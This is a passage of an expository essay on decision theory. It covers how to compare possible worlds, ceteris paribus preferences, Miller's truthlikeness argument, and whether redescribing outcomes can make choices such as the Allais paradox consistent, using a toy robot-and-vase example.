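A and B are equally good only in the negative sense, because the agent prefers A, with 100 "yes" answers, to a world with 92, but is indifferent between that world and B, which has 95. The positive sense is transitive and partitions the worlds into classes. But for this agent, two worlds are in the same class only if they have exactly the same number of "yes" answers, so small differences still matter.

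### Agents who consider the same worlds possible

Now suppose the owner is at work and doesn't know what has happened at home. She considers worlds 1, 2, 3 and 4 possible, while the robot considers 3, 4, 5 and 6 possible. They share worlds 3 and 4, which are one third of the six worlds.

World 3 doesn't specify which of ten pegs the owner's coat is hanging on. If we divide it into ten finer worlds, one for each peg, the owner and the robot share 11 worlds out of 15, or 73%. If we divide world 1 into ten instead, they share 2 out of 15, or 13%. The overlap differs even though neither of them has learned anything or changed their mind. Dividing world 3 into n parts gives an overlap of (n + 1)/(n + 5), which we can bring as close to 1 as we like by increasing n.

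Nobody could divide a complete world, but in practice the numbered "worlds" in a model are always classes of complete worlds, like the four in the vase example. The size of the overlap therefore depends on which differences the modeler chose to record. Dividing the worlds more finely can change this size, but not whether the two sets overlap or whether one contains the other.

Probabilities give a more stable measure. If each of the six worlds has a probability of 1/6, the total probability of the two shared worlds stays 1/3 however finely we divide them. In the same way, the total weight of the "up" branches stays the same when a physicist splits them. But we have to choose whose probabilities to use. The owner might give the shared worlds, 3 and 4, a combined probability of 0.9, while the robot gives them 0.2. A single figure for the overlap would need another set of weights that is neither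 the owner's nor the robot's.

Even a measure of overlap that everyone accepted would not reflect how different the unshared worlds are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), on what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another, compares the claim that there are ten planets with the claim that there are ten billion. The true number is eight, so both claims exclude the actual world, and they are about equally informative. But the second seems much further from the truth. To explain why, we need to say how similar worlds are, as well as which sets they belong to.

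### Other things equal

We can specify what two worlds must have in common before we compare them, instead of asking how much they overlap. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, trace this approach to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who published a logic of preference in 1963. Suppose you prefer your raincoat to your umbrella. You might still choose the umbrella with your boots over the raincoat without them. Von Wright excludes this comparison with a principle called amplification. Under this principle, preferring the raincoat means that you prefer it to the umbrella if you have your boots in both cases, and if you have them in neither. The same applies to every other basic statement that the preference doesn't mention.

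A preference that holds when all else is equal is different from one that holds when all else is normal. A man who prefers red wine to white won't want the red if only the red is poisoned. To keep all else equal, we compare the wines when both are poisoned or neither is, whereas to keep all else normal, we leave out poisoned wine altogether.

In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, Hansson (2009) recalls telling his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than any square table that does not "differ significantly" from it in height, wood, finish, price and so on, not that every round table is better than every square one.

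AI researchers took up the idea to explain what a program's goals imply about its preferences. A planning program's goal is the condition it tries to make true by finding suitable actions. On a simple reading, every world that meets the goal is at least as good as every world that doesn't. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, prove that this reading rules out trade-offs.

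Suppose the robot has two goals, a tidy room and a whole vase. "Tidy and broken" must be at least as good as "untidy and whole", because only the first is tidy, and the reverse must also hold, because only the second has a whole vase. The robot is therefore indifferent between them. With any number of independent goals, there are at most three levels of value: one for worlds that meet all the goals, one for worlds that meet some of them, and one for worlds that meet none. A robot with fifty goals would be indifferent between meeting 49 of them and meeting one.

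Doyle and his colleagues avoid this by comparing two worlds only if they match in every basic statement that doesn't affect whether the goal is met. "Tidy and whole" is then at least as good as "untidy and whole", but the two goals don't determine how "tidy and broken" compares with "untidy and whole".

If we read Hansson's word "significantly" as a limit on the number of differences, the difficulty returns. Suppose two worlds are equal enough if they differ in tidiness and at most one other fact. "Tidy and broken" and "untidy and whole" meet this condition, so the two goals again make the robot indifferent between them. A tolerance therefore has to specify which differences are too small to matter. In the table example, a price difference of €20 might be too small. If so, and if Hansson likes to save money, his remark implies that a round top is worth more than €20 to him.

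His earlier article *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) gives a general method for deriving such preferences from a ranking of "contextually complete" alternatives, which settle every question that matters in the context but not every question about the world. A function selects the pairs of alternatives that are relevant to a comparison, and a similarity relation can guide the selection. This relation doesn't have to be transitive, because selecting two worlds for comparison doesn't make them the same world. Overlap can therefore guide the selection even though it fails as a definition of sameness.

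Other-things-equal preferences usually leave some choices open. Hansson (2009), in *Constructing Combinative Preferences*, imagines someone who prefers orchestral music to chamber music and Baroque music to Romantic music. These two preferences don't determine whether the person would choose Baroque chamber music or a Romantic symphony.

### What to hold fixed

Let's return to the robot that loses utility when the vase breaks, and set its utilities as follows.

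| | Vase whole | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| Room tidy | 3 | 1 |
| Room untidy | 2 | 0 |

If we keep the state of the vase fixed, tidiness is always better. But we could instead fix whether exactly one of the statements "the room is tidy" and "the vase is whole" is true, or how many of them are true.

| What stays fixed | Tidy against untidy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the vase is whole | 3 against 2; 1 against 0 | Tidy is always better |
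| Whether exactly one statement is true | 3 against 0; 1 against 2 | Tidy is sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| How many statements are true | 1 against 2 | Untidy is better |

The last row contains a single comparison, because "tidy and broken" and "untidy and whole" are the only pair that differs in tidiness but has the same number of true statements. The utilities are the same in every row, and only the list of "other things" changes.

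Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, study the effect of such changes in general. They define a framing as a way of describing outcomes by a list of attributes, so that different outcomes have different lists. A condition is a goal in a framing if meeting it never makes an outcome worse when the other attributes stay the same. It is a strict goal if meeting it also makes some outcome better. They prove that if neither a condition nor its opposite is a strict goal in some framing, then either the agent is neutral about the condition in every framing, or the condition is a strict goal in one framing and its opposite is a strict goal in another.

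Their example is a person who prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain and to go without one in dry weather. If wearing a raincoat and being out in the rain are separate attributes, neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal. But wearing a raincoat becomes a goal if the attribute for rain is replaced with two others: wearing a raincoat when it is dry, and not wearing one when it is dry. Putting on the coat in dry weather then changes both of these attributes, so other things are never equal, and only the comparisons in wet weather remain.

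The robot is a counterexample to Wellman and Doyle's remark that a goal in an exact framing, where every combination of attributes is possible, is a goal in every framing. The first two rows of the table come from exact framings, but tidiness is a goal only in the first. Their formal result still holds because it also requires that any outcomes that match in the other attributes of the new framing match in those of the old one. The robot example doesn't meet this condition, because "tidy and whole" and "untidy and broken" match in the second row but not in the first.

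The same example shows why von Wright's amplification works only for basic statements. Logicians normally allow any statement to replace a letter in a general principle, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preference logic notes that amplification doesn't survive such substitution. If we replace a basic statement with "exactly one of 'tidy' and 'whole' is true", the principle requires a robot that wants tidiness to prefer "tidy and broken" to "untidy and whole". But this robot prefers "untidy and whole", which has a utility of 2, to "tidy and broken", which has a utility of 1.

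Van Benthem and his colleagues respond by making the list part of the preference. They attach a set of statements to each comparison and compare two worlds only if they agree on every statement in the set. In computer science, CP-nets (conditional preference networks) do something similar with a diagram of variables. An arrow from "weather" to "clothing" shows that the preferred clothing depends on the weather, and a table gives the preference for each kind of weather. This works well for the raincoat example, but someone has to choose the variables first.

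Wellman and Doyle suggest looking for more fundamental attributes. "I am dry", for example, explains why the coat is good in the rain and pointless otherwise. They also warn that achieving a goal can make things worse. If the robot breaks the vase to tidy the room, it achieves a goal but its utility falls from 2 to 1.

### Hot, rainy and minnesotan

The philosopher David Miller argued in the 1970s that logic alone gives us no reason to treat a statement like "exactly one of these is true" differently from a basic fact, even though it seems an artificial thing to hold fixed. He was criticising Pavel Tichý's proposal to measure how close a false description is to the truth by counting its mistakes about basic facts.

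The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on truthlikeness explains the argument with a weather report. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. We call the weather "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or neither. The true weather is then hot, minnesotan and arizonan. We can translate any report from one vocabulary to the other without losing information, but the number of mistakes in it can change.

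| Report in the usual words | Mistakes | The same report in the new words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The report that was closest to the truth is now the furthest from it. One might object that "minnesotan" is a compound of "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with the new words could say the same of "rainy", which they would define as "either hot and minnesotan or neither".

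Miller's argument raises a further problem for the threshold of 95 facts. We can make a new vocabulary by keeping the first of the 100 facts and replacing each of the others with the statement that it has the same answer as the first. If every answer in world A is "yes" and world B differs only in the first fact, the two worlds agree on 99 facts in the old vocabulary. In the new one, every answer is still "yes" in A but "no" in B, so they agree on none. Both vocabularies describe the same worlds and distinguish them equally well, but A and B meet the threshold only in the old one.

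"Exactly one of the two statements is true" works the same way. It is the negation of "either tidy and whole or neither", which has the same form as "minnesotan". Holding it fixed amounts to describing the robot's room in Miller's vocabulary.

### Choosing a vocabulary

One reply is that some properties are more natural than others. On this view, "hot" and "rainy" describe real divisions in the world, while "minnesotan" is an artificial construction. The philosopher David Armstrong held that we learn which properties are genuine from developed science. This reply depends on the assumption that only some of the predicates we can define correspond to real properties, and it is of little practical use unless we can find out which ones do.

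We might at least have evidence about which properties are genuine, for example if they are the ones that enter into causal relations. We could then average the distances under each candidate set of properties, weighted by our confidence in it. Suppose we are 80% confident in the usual weather words and 20% confident in Miller's. "Cold, rainy, windy" has an expected distance from the truth of 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 3 = 1.4, and "cold, dry, still" has 0.8 · 3 + 0.2 · 1 = 2.6. The first has the smaller expected distance as long as our confidence in the usual words is above a half.

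Natural properties may help with truthlikeness, but they are less promising for preferences. A shifting sand dune moves far more particles than a breaking vase, but the vase's owner doesn't care about the dune. To use natural properties here, we would have to assume that what people want matches the way physics divides the world.

Tichý offered a more radical reply, which was to deny that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. In the usual words, "hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" are neighbours, because they differ in one respect. Their supposed translations differ in all three. If being neighbours is part of what makes these possibilities what they are, at least one of the translations must be wrong. Worlds would then depend on similarity for their identity, so we couldn't first decide which worlds there are and then measure how alike they are. The cost is that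 people with different vocabularies may be unable to disagree about the weather, since they aren't describing the same possibilities. (An agent that changed its own ontology would have a similar problem in comparing its old goals with its new ones.)

For preferences, it seems more natural to start from the features the agent cares about. The economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List propose that an agent's preferences depend on the properties that are salient to it at the time. The agent compares two options by comparing the salient properties each one has, so options with the same salient properties are equally good. This gives a true partition, because "has the same salient properties as" is transitive. When the set of salient properties changes, the partition changes too, but the agent's way of weighing combinations of properties stays the same.

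The agent's preferences can help us choose between vocabularies. We can divide the robot's four worlds into two pairs by tidiness, by the state of the vase, or by whether exactly one of the statements is true. Any two of these divisions are enough to describe all four worlds. But tidiness and the vase are the only two for which the robot's preference about each doesn't depend on the value of the other. This is a good reason to say that the robot cares about tidiness and the vase.

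The same test can favour a word like "minnesotan". Doyle and his colleagues give an abstract ranking that would suit someone who wants a bridge. From best to worst, the outcomes are building both halves, building neither, building only the left half, and building only the right half. Neither half is a goal on its own, since half a bridge is worse than none. A planner that splits the project into two goals could stop after achieving one and leave things worse than before. If we instead describe the outcomes by whether the left half exists and whether the two halves match, each attribute has a better value that never changes. This agent cares about getting "either both halves or neither", even though that description has the same form as Miller's artificial predicates.

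An agent's concerns can determine which worlds count as the same, which logic alone can't do, but only if we already know how the agent ranks the worlds. So we can't use "the same world" to find out what the agent wants and then use what it wants to define "the same world".

*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) offers a partial answer that starts from choices between acts. In its example, a policymaker is deciding whether to raise the minimum wage to $15, a description that leaves open whether businesses will close or automate. In the model, the act leads to the "closest" state in which the minimum wage is $15, and the agent's preferences among acts determine which state is closest. Two policymakers can therefore mean different things by the same act. The construction requires these preferences to satisfy fairly demanding consistency conditions, and it takes the basic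 statements of the language as given.

A last reply is that how much each difference counts depends on the context. Lewis needed a similar way to weigh differences for statements about what would have happened. Suppose the vase is whole, and we say that it would have broken if the robot had hit it. A world in which the robot hits the vase and a small miracle saves it may match ours in more facts than one in which the vase breaks. If we only counted matching facts, we would then conclude that the vase would have survived. Lewis responded with a system of priorities that reduces the influence of such miracles. *Prioritised ceteris paribus logic for counterfactual reasoning* (Girard and Triplett, 2018) builds on this system by adding an other-things-equal clause that excludes the unwanted worlds.

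This reply must assume that the context supplies the weights, and weights alone don't fix the threshold. Suppose the vase has a weight of 10 and each of the other 99 facts has a weight of 0.05. Two worlds count as the same if the facts on which they differ have a total weight of at most 5. All the minor facts together weigh 4.95, so they can never make two worlds different, while a difference in the vase always does. This rule is transitive, but it only sorts worlds by the state of the vase. If each minor fact weighed 0.1, together they would weigh 9.9, and a chain of changes that were each within the limit could add up to more than the limit. In general, a weighted threshold gives a partition only if all the facts that are individually small enough to ignore are also small enough to ignore together. We could then replace the weights with a list of the facts that matter. Anyone who designs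 an impact measure, which penalises an AI system for changing its surroundings too much, has to choose such weights or such a list.

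## Can any set of choices be made consistent by dividing outcomes more finely?

When an agent's choices look inconsistent, we can often make them consistent by adding a fact to the list of facts that matter, so that one outcome becomes two. Philosophers call this redescription, or reindividuation.

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) examines the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who chooses between two holidays at a time. He picks Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and home over Rome because cities bore him. But he picks mountaineering over home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. His preferences form a circle, so no utility function can represent them, since the number for home would have to be greater than itself.

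Now suppose we split "home" according to what Maurice turned down.

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 0 |

Maurice now picks the option with the higher number in each of his three choices, so his preferences are no longer circular. The two stays at home are certainly different worlds, since Maurice turns down the mountains in only one of them, but the dispute is over whether they are also different outcomes.

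We split "home" only because Maurice told us about cowardice. His three choices also fit a ranking that splits Rome instead, with "Rome, having turned down mountaineering" at the top, followed by mountaineering, then home, then "Rome, having turned down home".

Schwarz's *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes* lists several cases where choices seem inconsistent until outcomes are divided more finely. The economist Amartya Sen describes a polite guest who takes the middle slice of cake when there are three, but takes the smallest when the largest has gone. Removing a slice she didn't want reverses her choice between the other two because the middle slice has become the largest on the plate. The economist Mark Machina describes a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, so according to expected utility theory she should value a coin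 toss between them exactly as highly as picking one, but she prefers to toss the coin. Her preference is consistent with the theory if a treat won in a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat handed to a favourite.

### A certain million

The most famous case is one that the French economist Allais published in 1953. An urn contains 100 numbered balls, and you draw one. You first choose between A and B, and then, as a separate problem, between C and D. (Allais's prizes were 100 and 500 million francs, but most people now use dollars.)

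| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people choose A and D. A makes them rich for certain, so they see no reason to gamble. In the second problem they will probably win nothing either way, and a prize five times as large seems worth giving up one chance in a hundred.

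No assignment of utilities to the three sums of money allows both choices. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing A over B requires

u(1) > 0.10 · u(5) + 0.89 · u(1) + 0.01 · u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 · u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 · u(1) > 0.10 · u(5) + 0.01 · u(0).

Choosing D over C requires

0.10 · u(5) + 0.90 · u(0) > 0.11 · u(1) + 0.89 · u(0),

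and subtracting 0.89 · u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 · u(5) + 0.01 · u(0) > 0.11 · u(1).

This is the reverse of the first result. We can also see the conflict in the table. A and B pay the same on balls 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Without that column, the two problems are identical. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a column in which the two options agree should not affect the choice, so someone who chooses A should also choose C.

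This principle is one of a family of conditions called independence. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) points out that Allais originally targeted a different member of the family, which is about lotteries with given probabilities and doesn't mention states such as ball numbers. Philosophers usually discuss the case using the urn, as we do here.

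To redescribe the choices, we look at ball 11. Someone who draws it after choosing B could have had a million for certain and threw it away. Someone who draws it after choosing D would most likely have got nothing anyway. So we replace the "nothing" in B with a new outcome, "nothing, after passing up a certain million", and call its utility n. Choosing A over B now requires only

0.11 · u(1) > 0.10 · u(5) + 0.01 · n,

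which no longer conflicts with choosing D over C.

This takes considerable regret. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then n has to be below 11 − 10 · u(5). If $5 million is worth 1.5, n must be below −4, so ending up with nothing in this way has to be more than four times as bad as winning a million is good. If it is worth only 1.2, n must be below −1. Anyone who explains the choices by regret is therefore making a claim about how strong the regret is, and we could ask the person who made the choices whether it is true.

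### Splitting without limit

Broome saw that redescription could explain away too much. Filipović illustrates this with Herb, an investor who cares only about his return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He has no information that supports this pattern; he just hates the thought of buying Fiat when he could buy Volkswagen, and likes it when the alternative is Renault. But if we can split "home" into two outcomes, we can split "Fiat" the same way. If we rank "Fiat instead of Renault" at the top and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" at the bottom, Herb's preferences become as consistent as Maurice's.

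We can make any record of choices consistent this way, whether it comes from a person, coin flips or an AI system. We describe each result as "prize x, from gamble g, chosen from menu M". Then we give a utility of 1 to every result of the gamble the agent picked and 0 to every result of the gambles it rejected, so each chosen gamble has an expected utility of 1 and each rejected one has 0. Since no result appears on two menus, no choice can conflict with another. If the agent chooses differently from the same menu on another day, we add the date to the description.

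The emptiness problem is that transitivity and independence, which are meant to distinguish consistent agents from inconsistent ones, rule out no set of choices if we can always split outcomes further. In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained that if we redescribe the Allais choices, "no longer is zero the same as zero".

The problem is especially serious for followers of David Hume, who hold that no preference is irrational on its own and that only combinations of preferences can be. If no combination is irrational either, rationality places no limits on what we want. Broome concluded that a theory of rationality needs rules about which things it makes sense to prefer, and that Humeans can't accept such rules.

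Decision theorists often defend transitivity with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves people with circular preferences poorer. This doesn't distinguish Maurice from Herb, because Maurice can also lose money this way, even though his finer preferences are transitive. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a trader €1 to change it for Rome, and another €1 to stay at home instead. The trader then offers him the mountains again for €1. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays, and he is back where he started with €3 less.

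Broome calls this sharp practice because the trader's last offer turned the home Maurice liked into one he disliked, as if someone had stolen his shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, and that an argument about exploitation should count this case as exploitation. Whoever is right, money pumps can't justify transitivity for the finer outcomes, because they require things people can trade, such as tickets. Nobody can sell Maurice "home, having turned down Rome" with a guarantee that he won't have to turn down anything else.

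### Rules for splitting

Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, which he calls a justifier. If it is reasonable to mind being a coward, Maurice has two different outcomes and his preferences are transitive. Otherwise he has only one, and his preferences are circular and therefore irrational. Herb is irrational because his Fiat shares bring the same return whatever else was on offer, so they count as one outcome.

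Broome also states the rule another way. We may list the two stays at home as separate outcomes, but if nothing justifies a preference between them, Maurice must be indifferent. His preferences are then inconsistent again, because he ranks one stay at home above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the other stay at home.

The economist and philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a similar rule. He says we should treat x and y as the same outcome exactly when rationality requires us to be indifferent between getting x for certain and getting y for certain. If rationality permits a preference whenever it doesn't require indifference, the two rules distinguish the same outcomes.

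Both rules need an account of which preferences are reasonable, and this is hard to supply. In Filipović's version of the story, Maurice worries about feeling silly instead of about cowardice. He knows that if he stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. For Broome, whether feeling silly is a justifier depends on whether it makes staying at home a worse outcome. But it is hard to see how to settle this without first deciding whether Maurice may reasonably mind feeling silly. If he may, we have to explain why Herb's hatred of Fiat doesn't count too, because it is also an unpleasant feeling that one particular alternative causes.

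Baccelli and Mongin add that "rational" is ambiguous in Broome's rule. It could mean only that a preference fits the agent's other aims. In that sense, the guest who wants to be polite has a good reason to distinguish the slices, and we needn't ask anything more. Or it could mean that the aim itself is good. Then we have to ask whether politeness is appropriate at this tea table, and perhaps whether it is a good institution. Decision theory was built to answer questions about rationality in the first sense.

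Schwarz objects to rules of this sort even when they give a clear answer. Suppose a shopper prefers the left-hand tin of two identical tins of soup and pays ten cents extra for it, and suppose reason requires her to be indifferent. Under Broome's first rule, the tins count as one outcome, so her utility function can't distinguish them, and paying the ten cents lowers her expected utility. But she is doing what she should do given what she wants. If anything is wrong, it is her preference for the left-hand tin. This objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to the other form of Broome's rule, which allows us to list the tins separately and treats the preference as the mistake.

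The philosopher James Dreier points out that someone might have failed to notice that their choices go round in a circle. We could invent an unusual preference that would make sense of those choices, but that wouldn't make the person rational, because they weren't acting on that preference. Dreier therefore wants to know what this particular agent cares about, and he proposes a way to find out.

After we split "home", transitivity no longer links any of the choices Maurice can actually make, but it still requires him to prefer "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering. He can never choose between these two, because staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering means turning down mountaineering. He can still imagine whether he would rather be at home than on a mountain if cowardice didn't come into it. His story holds up if he would, but if he would still rather be on the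 mountain, his preferences violate transitivity.

This test identifies people whose explanations don't match their preferences, but Herb passes it. When he thinks about Fiat in the setting where the alternative is Renault, he likes it, and he may well say that he prefers it to Volkswagen. Filipović takes this to show that the test is too weak. A Humean could reply that Herb's likes and dislikes are now very strange but not inconsistent. Giving that reply means conceding that his circle of choices was never evidence of irrationality.

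Mamou, whose position Filipović also discusses, thinks that deciding which description of a problem is right would be the task of a separate theory. Decision theory begins once we have a description that includes everything relevant to the agent. On this view, Maurice is irrational if his description lists only the three holidays, but not if it also includes cowardice. He can't offer the first description, be shown to have circular preferences and then switch to the second. Savage similarly required outcomes to include everything that matters to the agent.

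Mamou's proposal rules out excuses made up afterwards, but Herb can state his feelings about car companies in advance. Describing outcomes by features that also appear in other choices helps more. Suppose Maurice says he cares only about the destination and whether he is being a coward, and that cowardice lowers an outcome's value by 3 on the scale in the table. We then offer him a parachute jump worth 0.5, and he thinks refusing would be cowardly too. He should jump, because staying at home would be worth 3 − 3 = 0 once cowardice is counted. If he stays at home, either his account was wrong or he is inconsistent. The description we used to make every record of choices consistent gives no such prediction, because its labels never appear on more than one menu.

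### Is risk part of an outcome?

The Allais choices fit this pattern less neatly. Baccelli and Mongin object that the usual redescription adds regret to only one cell of the table. If you choose A and draw one of the first ten balls, you have missed out on $5 million, and presumably you regret that too.

Let's put regret in every square, measured as the difference between what you got and the best you could have got with that ball. We keep the utilities at 0, 1 and 1.5. With balls 1 to 10, A causes a regret of 0.5 and B causes none. With ball 11, A causes none and B causes a regret of 1. With the other balls, neither option causes regret. The figures for C are the same as for A, and those for D are the same as for B. A person who wants to minimize the greatest possible regret will therefore choose A and C, which is consistent with the sure-thing principle but isn't what Allais's subject does.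 More sophisticated rules that compare the options ball by ball have the same problem.

Disappointment is more promising. Here you compare your result with what the same gamble might have given you. The average utility of B is 1.04, so getting nothing is a big disappointment and getting $1 million is a very small one. Suppose we subtract from each result the amount by which it falls short of the gamble's average. B is then worth 0.994, which is less than the 1 for A, while D is worth 0.015 and C is worth 0.0121. These are the choices we wanted to explain. (Baccelli and Mongin use a rule that looks only at the worst result of each gamble. On their figures that rule actually picks C over D, because getting nothing disappoints you less if you expected less.)

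They argue that this explanation abandons the sure-thing principle, because how much a result counts now depends on what would have happened with other balls. A defender of redescription can correctly reply that we are still calculating an expected utility, since the disappointment is part of the outcome. But the principle then holds only because B and D no longer share an outcome with their alternatives on balls 12 to 100. Baccelli and Mongin think that in a successful explanation, the principle should require the second choice given the first, not merely permit it.

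They find a more satisfying case in another famous problem, due to Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains one red ball and two others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite. This time we can redescribe the states as well as the outcomes, so that the state is the contents of the urn and the outcome is your chance of winning.

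| Bet | Two black | One of each | Two yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Suppose the three kinds of urn are equally likely, and the value of a chance is its square root, so that improving a poor chance matters more than improving a good one. Red is then worth about 0.58 and black about 0.46, while "black or yellow" is worth about 0.82 and "red or yellow" about 0.80. One attitude to uncertain chances explains both choices without a special label for any bet.

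The philosopher Lara Buchak would treat the Allais choices in yet another way. In her theory of risk-weighted expected utility, an agent starts from the utility of a gamble's worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because improvements that are less than certain count for less than their probability. With the same utilities as before, B is worth

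0 + 0.99² · (1 − 0) + 0.10² · (1.5 − 1) = 0.9851,

so the agent prefers A. D is worth 0.10² · 1.5 = 0.015 and C is worth 0.11² · 1 = 0.0121, so it prefers D.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew showed that we can redescribe these preferences too, by keeping the ordinary rule and building the caution into the utilities. For example, we can subtract the same amount from the utility of every prize in a gamble to account for the gamble's riskiness.

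| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value | Charge on every prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1.04 | 0.9851 | 0.0549 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 | 0.0979 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.135 |

Once we subtract the charges, the expected utilities equal Buchak's values, so the two theories recommend the same choices and no experiment on choices between these gambles could distinguish them. Buchak rejects the redescription because she thinks it misrepresents what the cautious person wants, by treating caution as a second desire alongside the desire for money. That person may want only money. Her caution is a view about how to pursue money when she can't be sure of getting it, in particular about how far a good chance of a lot makes up for a small chance of nothing.

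Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, makes a similar complaint about properties that belong to a whole gamble rather than to any one of its results, such as certainty and hope. Faria interprets hope as a preference for finding out later, and would rather model when uncertainty ends than include hope in every outcome. But Faria concedes that no argument can completely defeat someone who insists on redescribing outcomes, and thinks different models suit different decisions.

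Dividing outcomes more finely also creates a technical difficulty for Savage's method of deriving utilities from preferences, which assumes that an agent can rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. If "$1 million, received for certain" is an outcome, one of these assignments provides it if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. No act could do that, because then the million wouldn't be certain. We would have to ask the agent to rank impossible acts, just as Dreier asks Maurice to imagine a choice he can't face. Filipović notes that Savage's theory already relies on some fairly artificial acts, so this may be acceptable. But the more we include in an outcome about the gamble it came from, the more of these comparisons will involve impossible acts.

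### To predict, to advise or to interpret

Schwarz would put no limits on redescription. An agent's only aim might be to behave in a certain way, and doing so would be an excellent means to that aim. So a general theory of how to pursue aims should be compatible with any behaviour. In Schwarz's view, the critics see a problem only because they want the theory for a different purpose.

Economists want to predict what people will buy. They can derive laws of supply and demand if they assume that utility depends on material goods, regardless of how people got them. The Allais choices are evidence against that assumption, and a theory that avoided this evidence by renaming the outcomes would be useless for forecasting. Philosophers, according to Schwarz, mostly use "utility" for whatever the agent ultimately cares about, including fairness and safety. For them, an outcome could be everything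 that would be the case if the agent chose the act, or a proposition as specific as the agent's concerns, as in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory. Neither group is justified in treating its own description as the original and the other's as a redescription.

Someone who wants predictions doesn't have to stick to material goods, though. The economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura have a theory in which a norm first removes the options it forbids and the agent then chooses the best of the rest. If Sen's guest may not take the largest slice, we can predict that she will take the second largest, whether there are four slices or forty. Baccelli and Mongin like this theory because it applies beyond the case that inspired it, though they note that it satisfies the usual consistency condition only trivially. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin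 and Baccelli 2020) also criticises redescription as a defence against the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes. Schwarz reports their view that modelling regret through finer outcomes would be "utterly unpractical", and allows that this may be true for some purposes.

Advising someone requires less than predicting their choices, because they can tell us what they care about. Suppose someone chooses A and D, then sincerely says that only the money matters to her and that she accepts expected utility theory. She has contradicted herself, as two lines of algebra show. She could give up A, give up D or decide that she does mind losing a guaranteed million. The theory doesn't determine which she should do, but it does rule out her combination of choices and statements. The construction that makes every record of choices consistent can't be used here, because she has already said that nothing about the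 menu matters to her. Schwarz's view is strongest in this case, but it implies that we can use the theory to criticize people's choices only when we know something about their aims that we didn't infer from those choices.

When we interpret someone, we see their choices and want to work out their aims. Another of Sen's examples shows that this is sometimes easy. A woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but when he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she decides not to go. It would be foolish to call her inconsistent, because she has learned from the second offer what kind of house it is, and "going there for tea" is no longer what she thought it was. Baccelli and Mongin suggest that Broome's rule is useful in such cases as a principle of charity. If we can't ask people what they had in mind, we should assume they noticed the kind of difference a reasonable person would notice.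 But charity can also hide a mistake, as Dreier warned, and we have no similarly obvious explanation for the Allais choices.

Filipović wants a theory that can give practical advice, and thinks finer outcomes make this harder. He would describe Maurice's options simply as home, Rome and mountaineering, because Maurice can choose these whatever else is on offer. Maurice's preferences then go round in a circle, and Filipović accepts that they are rational. He rejects the idea that transitivity binds everyone in every kind of decision. He mentions the economist Herbert Simon's advice to take the first option that is good enough. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he can book the first one he sees. He will never be caught in a money pump, because he doesn't keep trading up.

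This would make transitivity a substantial requirement again wherever it applies. But Filipović only sketches how to decide where it applies, based on how well different ways of choosing perform in different settings, and we can't measure performance without some idea of what counts as a good result. If Maurice's concern about being cowardly affects what counts as a good result, he may do worse by booking the first holiday he sees than by thinking about what he is refusing.

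It is also hard to separate coarse descriptions of outcomes from fine ones. Filipović allows that $100 you stole is a different outcome from $100 you received as a gift, because that difference doesn't depend on what else was on offer. "Home, having turned down mountaineering" fails this test, because mountaineering had to be on offer. Yet both the theft and the refusal are facts about how someone came to be where they are, and Maurice may still be thinking about the mountaineering trip long after it would have ended.

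## Does being consistent tell us what an AI will pursue?

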